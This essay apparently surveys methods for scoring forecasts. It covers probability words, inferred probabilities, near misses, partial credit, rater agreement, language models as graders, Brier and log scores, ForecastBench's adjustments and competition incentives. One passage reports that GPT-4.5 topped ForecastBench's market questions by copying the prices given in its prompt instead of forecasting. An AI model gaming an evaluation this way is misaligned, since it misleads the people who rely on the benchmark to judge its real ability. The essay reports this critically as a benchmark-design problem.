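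For most forecasters, then, replacing numerical probabilities with seven well-chosen words loses very little accuracy. But rounding to a midpoint assumes that the reader knows exactly which range each word covers. Some people read "likely" as anything from 0.3 to 0.8, so the loss in practice is probably larger. The forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average, and it is unclear how much precision is useful in forecasts made decades ahead.

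Confidence levels are also hard to score. Strictly speaking, confidence describes how well founded a judgement is. For example, most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Friedman and colleagues think that many analysts confuse confidence with probability. A scorer who codes "high confidence" as 83%, the midpoint of the top third of the probability scale, may be scoring a probability the analyst never gave.

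### Asking independent readers

A pundit who has never seen an official table of probability words can't have been using its definitions. For forecasts written without such a table, Lehner and colleagues asked readers to infer the probability from the whole document. The researchers extracted 237 predicted events from 14 published documents on political topics: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two from the US intelligence community. They kept the original wording even when it was very vague.

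The readers were six employees of the research organisation MITRE, most with backgrounds in intelligence or policy. Three read all 14 documents and the other three read only the two government ones. They wrote down the probability that the text implied, regardless of their own beliefs, and could decline to answer. Lehner and colleagues averaged the readers' probabilities. Other people, who hadn't seen the documents or the probabilities, judged whether each event had happened.

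The readers agreed fairly well. For the 201 events that all three main readers rated, the intraclass correlation was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.62 when all six readers read the same documents. Some readers also tended to give higher probabilities than others, with average ratings ranging from 0.62 to 0.71. Three readers gave probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50 for the event that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The people checking the outcome also disagreed about this event, so it was not scored.

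Of the 187 events that got a verdict, 115 had happened. The mean absolute error was 0.36, compared with 0.50 for giving every event 50%. The average inferred probability was 0.74 for events that happened and 0.52 for events that didn't. Calibration was much better, with an average gap of 11 percentage points between the inferred probabilities and the actual frequencies. For example, readers put 51 events at about 90%, and 41 of them (80%) happened.

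Lehner and colleagues argue that calibration is the only trustworthy measure of these here, because authors write about events that are uncertain but probable. Of the 187 forecasts, 61% had probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts near 75% would also have a mean absolute error of about 0.37.

The published counts also give a hit rate of 72%, counting a forecast as a hit when the outcome was on the side it favoured and leaving out the 13 events at about 50%. The Brier score is about 0.20, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting the overall frequency. The Canadian analysts' 0.074 is far better, but CI is almost the same in both studies, at 0.018 and 0.016. Nearly all of the difference in Brier score comes from how well the forecasts separated what happened from what didn't. The Canadians may have known more or had easier questions,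 or readers may have lost some of the information in the 14 documents when they had to guess the probabilities.

Eleven of the documents were already out of date when the volunteers read them, so the readers might have given higher probabilities to events they knew had happened. To check, Lehner and colleagues had them read three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 early that year. Calibration was about the same as for the older Stratfor documents, and the forecasts separated the outcomes better, which is the opposite of what hindsight would produce. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the documents also differed in content. The one on Sudan included 14 events that didn't happen, to which readers had given an average probability of 7.5%, and these easy cases probably account for much of the improvement.

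Readers' own opinions may be a bigger problem than hindsight. Stastny and Lehner used the method again to compare 41 intelligence reports with a prediction market run inside the US intelligence community. Five experienced analysts gave their own probabilities for 99 questions, then read the reports and gave the probabilities that the reports implied. The market did better than the reports. But Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own probabilities and those they attributed to the reports. He argues that the readers had substituted their own views, and that the study had therefore compared the market with five other analysts. The readers' mean Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so how accurate the reports appeared depended on who read them.

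Mandel is right that asking for personal views first was a poor design. His correlations are less convincing, because a sensible reader and a sensible report should both give a far-fetched event a low probability. Each reader also answered a different selection of questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the spread in their scores. Stastny and Lehner had avoided the first problem with the correlations by checking whether readers whose own probability was above the average reading of the report also gave an above-average reading. The two were on the same side of the average 61% of the time. No influence would give 50%, so this suggests a real but modest bias.

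Scorers can reduce it by asking for the implied probability first, or by never asking for the reader's own view. Lehner and colleagues also recommend including some readers who know nothing about the subject. A language model could be an extra reader and process far more text than six professionals, but, as with the Hacker News comments, its training data may include the outcomes of old forecasts. Scorers could test for this by comparing the model's probabilities with those of human readers on both old and new forecasts.

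## Judging near misses, late arrivals and disputed terms

Once a claim has a probability, the scorer needs an outcome to compare it with. The outcome is hard to decide when the predicted thing arrives late or in a form the forecaster didn't describe, or when the claim depends on a word such as "routinely" that people read differently.

### The right thing at the wrong date

Under the strict rule, which the State of AI Report uses, anything that happens after the deadline is a miss. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. Its publisher graded this a miss in 2019. Chips were at the centre of export controls by 2022, but the publisher argues that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The rule is reasonable for one-year forecasts, since anyone who acted on this one would have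 moved about three years too soon.

The lenient rule allows a grace period, such as the two years Armstrong gave Kurzweil. The grace period should be longer for longer-range forecasts, because two extra years add only 20% to the time allowed for a ten-year forecast but triple it for a one-year forecast.

Ignoring dates can change which methods look best. Fye (2013) found that quantitative methods produced the most accurate technology forecasts, while methods that rely on experts produced the most forecasts that had come true, regardless of date.

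A grace period also has to extend both before and after the deadline. Suppose an optimist predicts that each of ten technologies will be in use by the end of 2030, and a sceptic predicts that none of them will. Three come into use by the end of 2028, one in 2030, three in 2031 or 2032, and three after 2032.

| Rule | Optimist's hit rate | Sceptic's hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| No grace period | 40% | 60% |
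| Two years for late arrivals only | 70% | 60% |
| Two years either side | 70% | 70% |

In the second row, only the optimist benefits from the grace period. In the third, the sceptic also gets credit for the technology that arrived in 2030, because "not by 2030" was wrong by less than a year. Moving the deadline to 2032 for both forecasters would cut the sceptic's hit rate to 30%, because it would grade a claim the sceptic never made. The same symmetry applies to forecasts for a particular year. A scorer who accepts "in 2030" as correct for a 2032 arrival should also accept it for a 2028 arrival.

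Grace periods don't suit numerical probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and it happens in 2031, the Brier score is 0.01 under the original deadline and 0.81 under an extended one. The forecaster would probably have given a higher probability for the later date, so extending the deadline scores the forecast against a question the forecaster didn't answer.

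For claims without probabilities, scorers can avoid some of the trouble by recording content and timing separately. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that a panel judged fewer than half of 100 forecasts by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener "good and timely", a combined rating that doesn't show how many were good but late.

### The right thing in another form

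In 1964 Asimov predicted that transparent cubes for three-dimensional viewing would be appearing by 2014, and that a popular exhibit at the 2014 World's Fair would be a life-size version that showed ballet and slowly revolved. Arb graded the prediction as wrong. When Karnofsky's post appeared on a forum, one reader argued that it was a near miss because 3D televisions existed by 2014. Arb's data collector replied that viewers couldn't look at those from every angle. Another reader said that virtual reality headsets could already show a life-size dancer, and concluded that the prediction was wrong but people had found a better way to do the same thing.

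The strict rule counts a forecast as correct only if the object the forecaster described appears, while the lenient rule accepts anything that does the same job. The lenient rule is attractive for old forecasts because people in 1964 could foresee a demand for three-dimensional entertainment but couldn't picture a headset. But a scorer can describe the job so loosely that almost anything does it. In the same discussion, one commenter called a set of 1899 French illustrations of life in 2000 comically bad, while another said they were more than half accurate if judged by function rather than appearance. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, complains that poor predictors advertise past statements that only "vaguely sounded similar to an accurate prediction".

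Asimov's cubes should probably be scored as a miss, since most of what he wrote describes the device. His prediction that laser beams would replace electric currents and radio waves in communication is harder to judge. A reader proposed fibre-optic cables, which were in use by the 2020 target date, as a near miss, but the data collector thought Asimov meant beams through open space, because he mentioned satellites in the same sentence. Another reader pointed out that SpaceX was about to link its satellites by laser, which fits that reading but came after the target date. A codebook that allows near misses on both form and date should specify whether an outcome that misses on both can still count.

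### "Routinely", "most" and "regularly"

Unlike "most", "routinely" has no natural threshold. A strict scorer might require something to happen on the majority of relevant occasions, while a lenient one might accept anything that no longer surprises people. Ordinary usage favours the lenient reading, because we say people routinely travel by plane even though few of them fly on any given day. The strict reading better protects against forecasters who claim success from a handful of examples.

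A prediction can include numbers and still have disputed terms. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. The price and deadline were clear, but near the end of 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something. An arbiter had to resolve the dispute and define the terms more precisely.

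Tournament organisers try to settle such questions in advance. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ran a question on whether Chinese military or other maritime security forces would fire upon another country's vessel in the South China Sea in early 2021. It defined "fires upon" as discharging a weapon with lethal intent, and excluded water cannons and rubber bullets. This prevents the most likely arguments, though someone may still have to judge intent.

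Forecasters can also disagree about what a fairly precise question is asking. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls an IARPA tournament question on whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters read it as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. According to Tetlock, the investigators did find evidence of polonium, and the best forecasters had considered several ways it could have got into the body. A scorer should follow the wording here, because the tests could detect polonium but couldn't establish who, if anyone, had put it there.

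The organiser can void a question if its wording doesn't settle the outcome. Anthony, in *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, asked Metaculus users whether there would be "significant progress" in a contest that tests whether programs can work out what a pronoun refers to. The 72 forecasters gave a combined probability of 33%, and Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous". The platform reserves sole discretion over all final resolutions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the share of questions Metaculus has voided at about 8%.

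*Systematizing Epistemics* recommends choosing the final decision-maker beforehand, but people may still not accept the decision. A commenter there became much less comfortable using the prediction market Polymarket after it, in the commenter's opinion, changed the resolution criteria for its US election market.

### Partial credit

The scorer can also give a near miss partial credit instead of choosing between the strict and lenient rules. The State of AI Report gives half credit when a forecast was right about the general direction but failed a specific condition, for example because a different company did what was predicted. Its publisher has also graded the 2025 edition's ten forecasts, as 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses.

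| Edition | Full hits only | Half credit for partials | Partials count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All 69 forecasts since 2018 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

Between the two editions, the report's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points, by 15 or not at all, depending on the rule. The publisher advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

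Partial credit also works with the Brier score. Let the resolution $x$ be any number from 0 to 1, and let $m$ be the value the forecaster expects it to have on average. If the forecaster reports $p$, the expected score is

$$E\left[(p-x)^2\right] = (p-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x).$$

The variance doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is $p = m$, and the score remains proper. But $m$ now depends on the rater as well as on the probability of the event. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that the event happens exactly as predicted, a 30% chance of a near miss and a 10% chance of nothing similar. The best report is 0.60 if near misses count for nothing, 0.75 if they get half credit and 0.90 if they count as hits, so forecasters who don't know the rule have to guess it.

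*Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, is an extreme case because, if no clear result appeared by the end of 2025, it would resolve to the question writer's own probability that such an AI was possible. Traders therefore had to predict the writer's opinion as well as AI progress. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the organisers of the IARPA tournament avoided this by scoring every outcome as 0 or 1.

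Scorers who use partial credit should also publish the formula. With half credit, a forecast of 0.9 scores $(0.9-0.5)^2 = 0.16$. Another reasonable method is to average the scores for "true" and "false", weighted by the credit given, which gives $(0.01+0.81)/2 = 0.41$. For credit $x$, the gap between the two methods is $x(1-x)$ whatever the forecast, or 0.25 for half credit. The choice makes the scores look very different but doesn't affect who did better on the same questions.

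### Three lines by Heinlein

In the same forum discussion, a reader challenged three of Arb's grades for predictions that Heinlein made around 1949. The first prediction was "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb had marked this as wrong because it took Heinlein to mean mass space travel. The reader objected that Heinlein wrote the sentence eight years before the first satellite, and that it doesn't mention the public. The data collector then quoted the preceding passage, in which a couple discuss visiting an elderly aunt on the Moon. The reader found a copy of the book and accepted that the context considerably favoured Arb's reading.

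The second prediction was that a continent-wide radar network, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb had graded it as correct, apparently because of autopilots and a US Air Force airborne command post. The reader thought Heinlein meant that computers would fly the planes from a central system, and the data collector agreed. Arb had already noticed the error but had corrected the wrong copy of its data. The data collector proposed changing the grade to "ambiguous", but the reader considered the prediction a complete miss. The reader seems right, because Heinlein wrote in 1980 that such a system "ought to be built".

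The data collector and the reader never agreed about the third prediction, that interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door, "C.O.D.", and is yours when you pay for it. The data collector took "C.O.D.", or "cash on delivery", to mean that travel would be so cheap and ordinary that customers needn't pay in advance, and so judged it a failed prediction of commercial travel. The reader took it as a conditional forecast that the technology would be available to anyone willing to fund it, and argued that there would be no need to mention payment if the trip were cheap. In a 1965 follow-up, Heinlein wrote that "we are paying for it and the cost is high", which suggests that government spending counted as payment. But the reader admitted that this could also count against Heinlein, since people had paid and nobody had travelled to another planet. Heinlein may also have written the follow-up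 to rescue the prediction.

In Karnofsky's figures, 60 of Heinlein's predictions had a clear verdict, so reversing one verdict changes his 32% hit rate by 1.7 percentage points. In the difficult category, he had 1 right and 16 wrong, so reversing one verdict could reduce his hit rate to zero or double it.

Arb made these corrections possible by publishing its data. Karnofsky reports that Arb offered $5 for every cell it changed in response to a criticism and promised to log all criticisms, including those it rejected. The reader was offered $10 for the aircraft correction. Paying for corrections is a cheap way to find errors, but the errors found this way aren't a representative sample. Heinlein's admirers will mostly check predictions scored as misses, and his critics will mostly check those scored as hits. A scorer who also paid someone to recheck a random selection could estimate how many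 errors remain.

### Measuring how far raters agree

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of claims to which two raters give the same grade. It can be misleading when most claims are false.

| | Rater B: true | Rater B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: true | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: false | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 claims, but raters who each called a random 10% of claims true would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of language models as graders, gives the formula as

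$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82) = 0.44$. If the raters had each called half the claims true and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The second case is close to a real result in *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), where a language model and a majority of human raters agreed on 91.7% of 60 items, for a kappa of 0.81.

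Both raters in the table would publish a hit rate of 10%, so a reader who saw only the totals would not know that they disagreed. Five claims were rated true by both raters and 15 by at least one, so the hit rate is 5% if a hit needs both votes and 15% if it needs only one.

Mistakes by raters can also bias the hit rate. Let $\theta$ be the true hit rate, $q_1$ the chance that the rater recognises a true claim and $q_0$ the chance that the rater recognises a false one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the measured hit rate as

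$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

If a rater correctly grades 90% of the forecasts that came true and 90% of those that didn't, a forecaster with a true hit rate of 10% appears to have 18%, and one with 90% appears to have 82%. Careless grading makes bad forecasters look better and good ones look worse, even when the rater favors neither.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reversing the formula to recover the true rate:

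$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

To use the correction, the scorer first estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a set of claims with known answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For a rater who is right 60% of the time on both kinds of claim, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of 2 percentage points in $p$ becomes 10 points in the corrected figure. The method also assumes that somebody knows the right answers, but for a claim about what people "routinely" do, the best available answer may be a panel's verdict. In that case, the correction only shows what the panel would have said.

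### Choosing the grader

Forecasters who grade their own predictions know what they meant, but they benefit from generous readings. It helps that the State of AI Report's publisher, which grades its own predictions, never edits the original wording and gives a reason for every verdict. Volunteer graders have less at stake, though Armstrong's volunteers often disagreed with each other.

Outside raters are more trustworthy if they don't know whose claim they are grading or what probability it received. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used blinded human raters to check how a language model had graded the reasoning behind forecasts of 170 events. The raters didn't see which model had written the reasoning or what grades it had received. Their ratings differed from the grading model's by 0.42 points on average on a 1-to-5 scale. Blinding is harder with famous predictions, because many raters will recognise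 a passage by Kurzweil.

Language models are most useful as graders when the answer is clear but its wording varies. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses one to recognise that "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are the same answer, which simple text matching can miss.

Models can also look up outcomes. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents resolve 1,499 questions that other agents had written with precise criteria. Three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro graded each question, and one based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided the 131 on which they disagreed. An expert then resolved a random 100 questions by hand, averaging 13 minutes on each, and found four errors: two wrong yes/no verdicts and two questions that should have been void. If the sample had the same mix of verdicts as the full set, the agents' kappa with the expert was about 0.9.

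The agents' weakness was that they rarely recognized when a question couldn't be resolved. On their own, the three Gemini agents would have voided none of the 1,499 questions, partly because they accepted search results without checking whether the rules allowed those sources.

A few wrong verdicts can matter when forecasters have similar scores. If two verdicts in 100 were wrong, both on questions where the forecaster had given 95% to the correct answer, the average Brier score would rise by 0.018. The gap between two of the models that forecast these questions, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, was 0.015. But the same wrong verdicts apply to both models, so they distort the comparison less than the individual scores.

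Scorers agree exactly less often when the scale is finer. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model judge matched the consensus of five experts on 92% of items when judging validity, but on 66.7% when rating another quality on a five-level scale. Nearly all the disagreements on that scale were by one level. A scorer who gives partial credit should therefore expect many small disagreements and measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones.

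When people disagree about a judgment, using a model as the judge doesn't resolve the disagreement. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), human experts judged how satisfied the parties to a dispute were, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of only 0.344. The models' kappas with the human majority ranged from 0.229 to 0.358. Deciding whether a technology is "common" may be more like judging satisfaction than like matching names.

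Few trials have tested models on loosely worded predictions, which cause most of the grading problems. In Sage's trial, the model agreed with 7 of Arb's 10 grades, but the sample is so small that the long-run agreement rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The model generally graded more harshly than Arb, and Spicer had adjusted the prompt a few times to bring its grades closer to Arb's, so the result isn't an independent test. He expected to reach about 90% agreement with more examples. But closer agreement wouldn't necessarily make the grades more accurate, since a model that matched Arb's original grades perfectly would have wrongly marked Heinlein's prediction about aircraft as right.

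## Choosing the measure and the baseline

Even when everyone agrees on the probabilities and the outcomes, the scorer has to choose a formula and a baseline. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting whether tornadoes would occur in different parts of the United States. About 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, but he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado.

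| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of the 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right in the 2,752 cases without one, or 98.2%. Yet Finley clearly knew something about tornadoes, because they followed 28% of his warnings, about 15 times the overall rate of 1.8%.

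A skill score corrects for easy successes by measuring how far a forecaster gets from a baseline towards perfection. The Heidke skill score uses chance as the baseline:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{share correct} - \text{share correct by chance}}{1 - \text{share correct by chance}}$$

This is Cohen's kappa with the outcomes in place of the second rater. Someone who issued 100 warnings at random would have been right about 94.74% of the time, so Finley's skill is $(0.9661-0.9474)/(1-0.9474) = 0.36$. Always saying "no tornado" or always saying "tornado" scores 0. The meteorologists Wilson and Ebert call a score "equitable" if it gives constant and random forecasts the same bad result.

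With "never a tornado" as the baseline instead, Finley's skill is −44/51, or −0.86, because he made 44 more errors than that rule would have. This baseline is reasonable only if a false alarm is as bad as a missed tornado.

When most predictions about a technology fail, someone who knows nothing about it can also get a high hit rate by denying them all. Elon Musk got 7 of 43 dated predictions right, so someone who had denied all 43 would have had a hit rate of 84%.

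### The Brier score and the log score

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that there are infinitely many proper scoring rules. These rules all reward honesty, but they penalise mistakes differently, so two rules can rank the same forecasters differently.

The log score is $\ln f$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-f)$ if it doesn't, where $f$ is the stated probability. It is never above zero. Suppose five forecasters predict the same ten events, each using one probability for all ten, and nine happen.

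| Probability given to every event | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.130 | −0.441 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | −0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.098 | −0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.100 | −0.692 |

The forecaster at 0.90 gets the best Brier score and the best log score, because the events happened 90% of the time. The forecaster at 0.99 beats the one at 0.70 on the Brier score but does worse on the log score. The forecaster at 0.999 gets a respectable Brier score, but a log score almost as bad as that of someone who says 50% every time.

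The log score is better than the Brier score for rare events with serious consequences. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 1.00, although the second forecaster was far more mistaken. Their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2.

The log score also makes it easier to score multi-part forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that offices adopt AI assistants and, if they do, a 50% chance that they employ fewer clerks. The probability of both is 35%. If both happen, the total log score is the same whether or not the scorer splits the forecast, because $\ln 0.7 + \ln 0.5 = \ln 0.35$. Splitting it does change the total Brier score, from 0.42 for the whole forecast to 0.34 for the two parts.

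The advantage of the Brier score is that no single claim can score worse than 1. A forecaster who gives 100% to something that doesn't happen gets a log score of minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. That is harsh if the verdict was disputable, or if the forecaster only wrote "will" and the scorer coded it as 100%. The scorer could cap all probabilities at 99% or 99.9%, but the cap is another coding choice. In the table, raising it from 99% to 99.9% changes the log score from −0.470 to −0.692.

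The Brier score is probably the safer choice for found predictions, where the scorer often supplies the probabilities and the verdicts can be unreliable. The case for the log score is stronger when forecasters enter their own probabilities on clearly defined questions. Publishing both scores takes almost no extra work.

### What goes into a Brier score

The split that Mandel and Barnes used for the Canadian intelligence analysts works for any set of yes/no forecasts. If $\bar{o}$ is the share of events that happened, $w_k$ is the share of forecasts that gave probability $f_k$, and $\bar{o}_k$ is how often those events happened, then

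$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}}.$$

Mandel and Barnes call these parts VI, CI and DI. Statisticians often call DI "resolution", but it has nothing to do with deciding whether an event happened. Merkle and Hartman (2018) use the clearer term "discrimination" in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*.

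If we read Finley's forecasts as 100% and 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, which is uncertainty (0.0179) plus miscalibration (0.0186) minus discrimination (0.0025). His warnings contained useful information, but saying "tornado" when the chance was 28% hurt his score far more than that information helped it. If he had said 28% in those cases and 0.9% in the others, his score would have been 0.015, about 14% better than always forecasting 1.8%. Nobody could have known those exact figures in advance, but even a rough probability would have helped. Wilson and Ebert argue that a yes/no weather forecast can almost always be seen as misstating what the forecaster believes.

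The split is harder to interpret when the questions are about different subjects. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten governments a 90% chance of surviving the year, and nine survive. If every question asks "Will the government survive?", discrimination is zero because all the forecasts are the same. If five of the questions, including the one about the government that fell, instead ask "Will the government fall?", the forecasts for those five become 10%. The Brier score is still 0.09, but uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.24, miscalibration from 0 to 0.01 and discrimination from 0 to 0.16. The forecaster now appears good at telling events apart, although only the wording has changed.

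Daily rain forecasts don't have this problem, because "yes" always means rain. For mixed questions, Merkle and Hartman suggest regrouping the possible answers in many ways and averaging the results.

### Different dates and skipped questions

Mixed question sets also need weights. In the IARPA tournament, some questions were open for less than a week and others for months, and competitors had to update their forecasts daily. The organisers averaged the daily scores for each question first, and then averaged over the questions. For yes/no questions, this gives

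$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}(f_{ij}-o_j)^2,$$

where $J$ is the number of questions, $n_j$ is the number of days that question $j$ was open, and $f_{ij}$ is the forecast on day $i$. (The tournament used Brier's 0-to-2 scale, which doubles these values.)

If a forecaster averages 0.30 on a question open for 100 days and 0.05 on one open for five, weighting the two questions equally gives 0.175. Pooling all 105 daily scores gives 0.288, almost all of it from the long question. Merkle and Hartman use the same weights when they split the score into its parts.

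Daily averaging also makes it fairer to compare people who forecast at different times. Later forecasts are usually easier, so scoring only each person's last forecast would reward whoever updated latest. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

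But a daily average can stop being proper if a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question is set to run for four days, and a forecaster sees a 20% chance that the event happens on the first day and no chance after that. If it happens, the first day's score is the whole average. If it doesn't, the first day counts for only a quarter of the average, and the forecaster can report 0% on the other three days. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 50% on the first day instead of 20%, under either the Brier score or the log score.

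Metaculus (2022) avoided this by dividing by the full planned number of days, even when a question closed early. In the formula above, $n_j$ counts only the days a question was open, so the IARPA tournament's score seems to have had this flaw.

When a forecaster skips a question, the scorer can ignore it, fill in a forecast, or compare two forecasters only on the questions both answered. Suppose one forecaster answers five easy questions with an average Brier score of 0.05 and skips five hard ones. Another answers all ten, averaging 0.05 on the easy ones and 0.20 on the hard ones. The crowd averages 0.22 on the hard ones.

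| Treatment of the skipped questions | Forecaster who skipped five | Forecaster who answered all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| Compare shared questions only | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Fill in the crowd's forecast | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| Fill in 50% | 0.150 | 0.125 |

Ignoring skipped questions rewards people for avoiding hard ones, while filling in 50% penalises anyone who doesn't have time for everything. Where there is a crowd, filling in its forecast is a good compromise. Metaculus used a version of this in 2022, scoring each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the median probability. Missing days scored 0, as if the forecaster had entered the median. In its worked example, someone missed the first day and then gave 90% to an event that happened, while the median went from 25% to 55%. The daily scores were 0, 1.28, 0.49 and 0.49, averaging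 about 0.57.

Copying the median also scores 0, which is better than it sounds because the median is hard to beat. Metaculus calculated that in one of its tournaments under the original system, a bot that copied the median on every question would have finished first and won around 15% of the prize money. Metaculus therefore began hiding the median at the start of each question and made prizes depend on how much of that period a person's forecasts covered.

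### Adjusting for difficulty

If two forecasters share no questions, the scorer has to estimate how hard each set was, and can learn little about that from raw Brier scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the gap between guessing 50%, which scores 0.25, and forecasting as well as skilled humans at 0.04 points for sports and 0.13 for Metaculus questions. A score of 0.21 would therefore match skilled humans on the sports questions but be poor on Metaculus.

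ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, has to make this adjustment because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket ("market questions"). The other half come from templates applied to data series such as share prices ("dataset questions"). Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that the dataset questions use a two-way fixed effects model, which can be written as

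$$b_{iq} = \alpha_i + \gamma_q + \varepsilon_{iq}.$$

Here $b_{iq}$ is forecaster $i$'s Brier score on question $q$, $\alpha_i$ measures how badly the forecaster does in general, $\gamma_q$ measures how hard the question is, and $\varepsilon_{iq}$ is the residual. Forecasters who answered both sets of questions link the two groups.

For example, suppose superforecasters score 0.10 on questions from 2024 and a new AI system scores 0.17 on questions from 2026. An older AI system answered both sets and scored 0.14 on the first and 0.20 on the second. The newer questions seem to be harder by 0.06, so the new system's score is equivalent to about 0.11 on the older ones, and the superforecasters lead by only 0.01. But if the older system did worse in 2026 because its knowledge was out of date, the adjustment would overestimate the difficulty of the newer questions and make the new system look better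 than it is.

ForecastBench measures the difficulty of market questions by the market's error. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, reports that the adjustment subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due from each forecast's score. Copying that price therefore gives an adjusted score of zero, however hard the questions are. ForecastBench then adds a constant, 0.077 in *The copier line*, to return the scores to a familiar scale. The superforecasters beat the price by 0.017, so they scored 0.060. Comparing them with later AI systems therefore assumes that beating the market by 0.017 was as hard in 2024 as in 2026.

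The overall score gives dataset and market questions equal weight, although the superforecasters have 521 resolved dataset questions and only 57 market ones. Each market question therefore counts about nine times as much as a dataset question. A few surprising market outcomes could noticeably change the result.

Another problem is that an AI system given the market price can score well by copying it. In the results Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best AI system on market questions, ahead of newer models. It had copied the prices in its prompt, which were typically ten days old. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. ForecastBench also has a leaderboard for models that don't see the prices, which is a better test of a model's own judgement.

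### Why the top scorer may not be honest

Even a proper rule can reward misreporting when contestants care only about finishing first. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimate to 80%.

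They also describe a real case, a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a clear leader can improve her chance of winning by understating her confidence, however many events there are. Suppose she correctly believes that nine independent events each have a 90% chance, while everyone else says 50%. If she reports 90%, she needs seven of the events to happen to win on the Brier score. If she reports 70%, she needs only six, which raises her chance of winning from 95% to 99%. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13, but she is far enough ahead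 that the change still helps her win.

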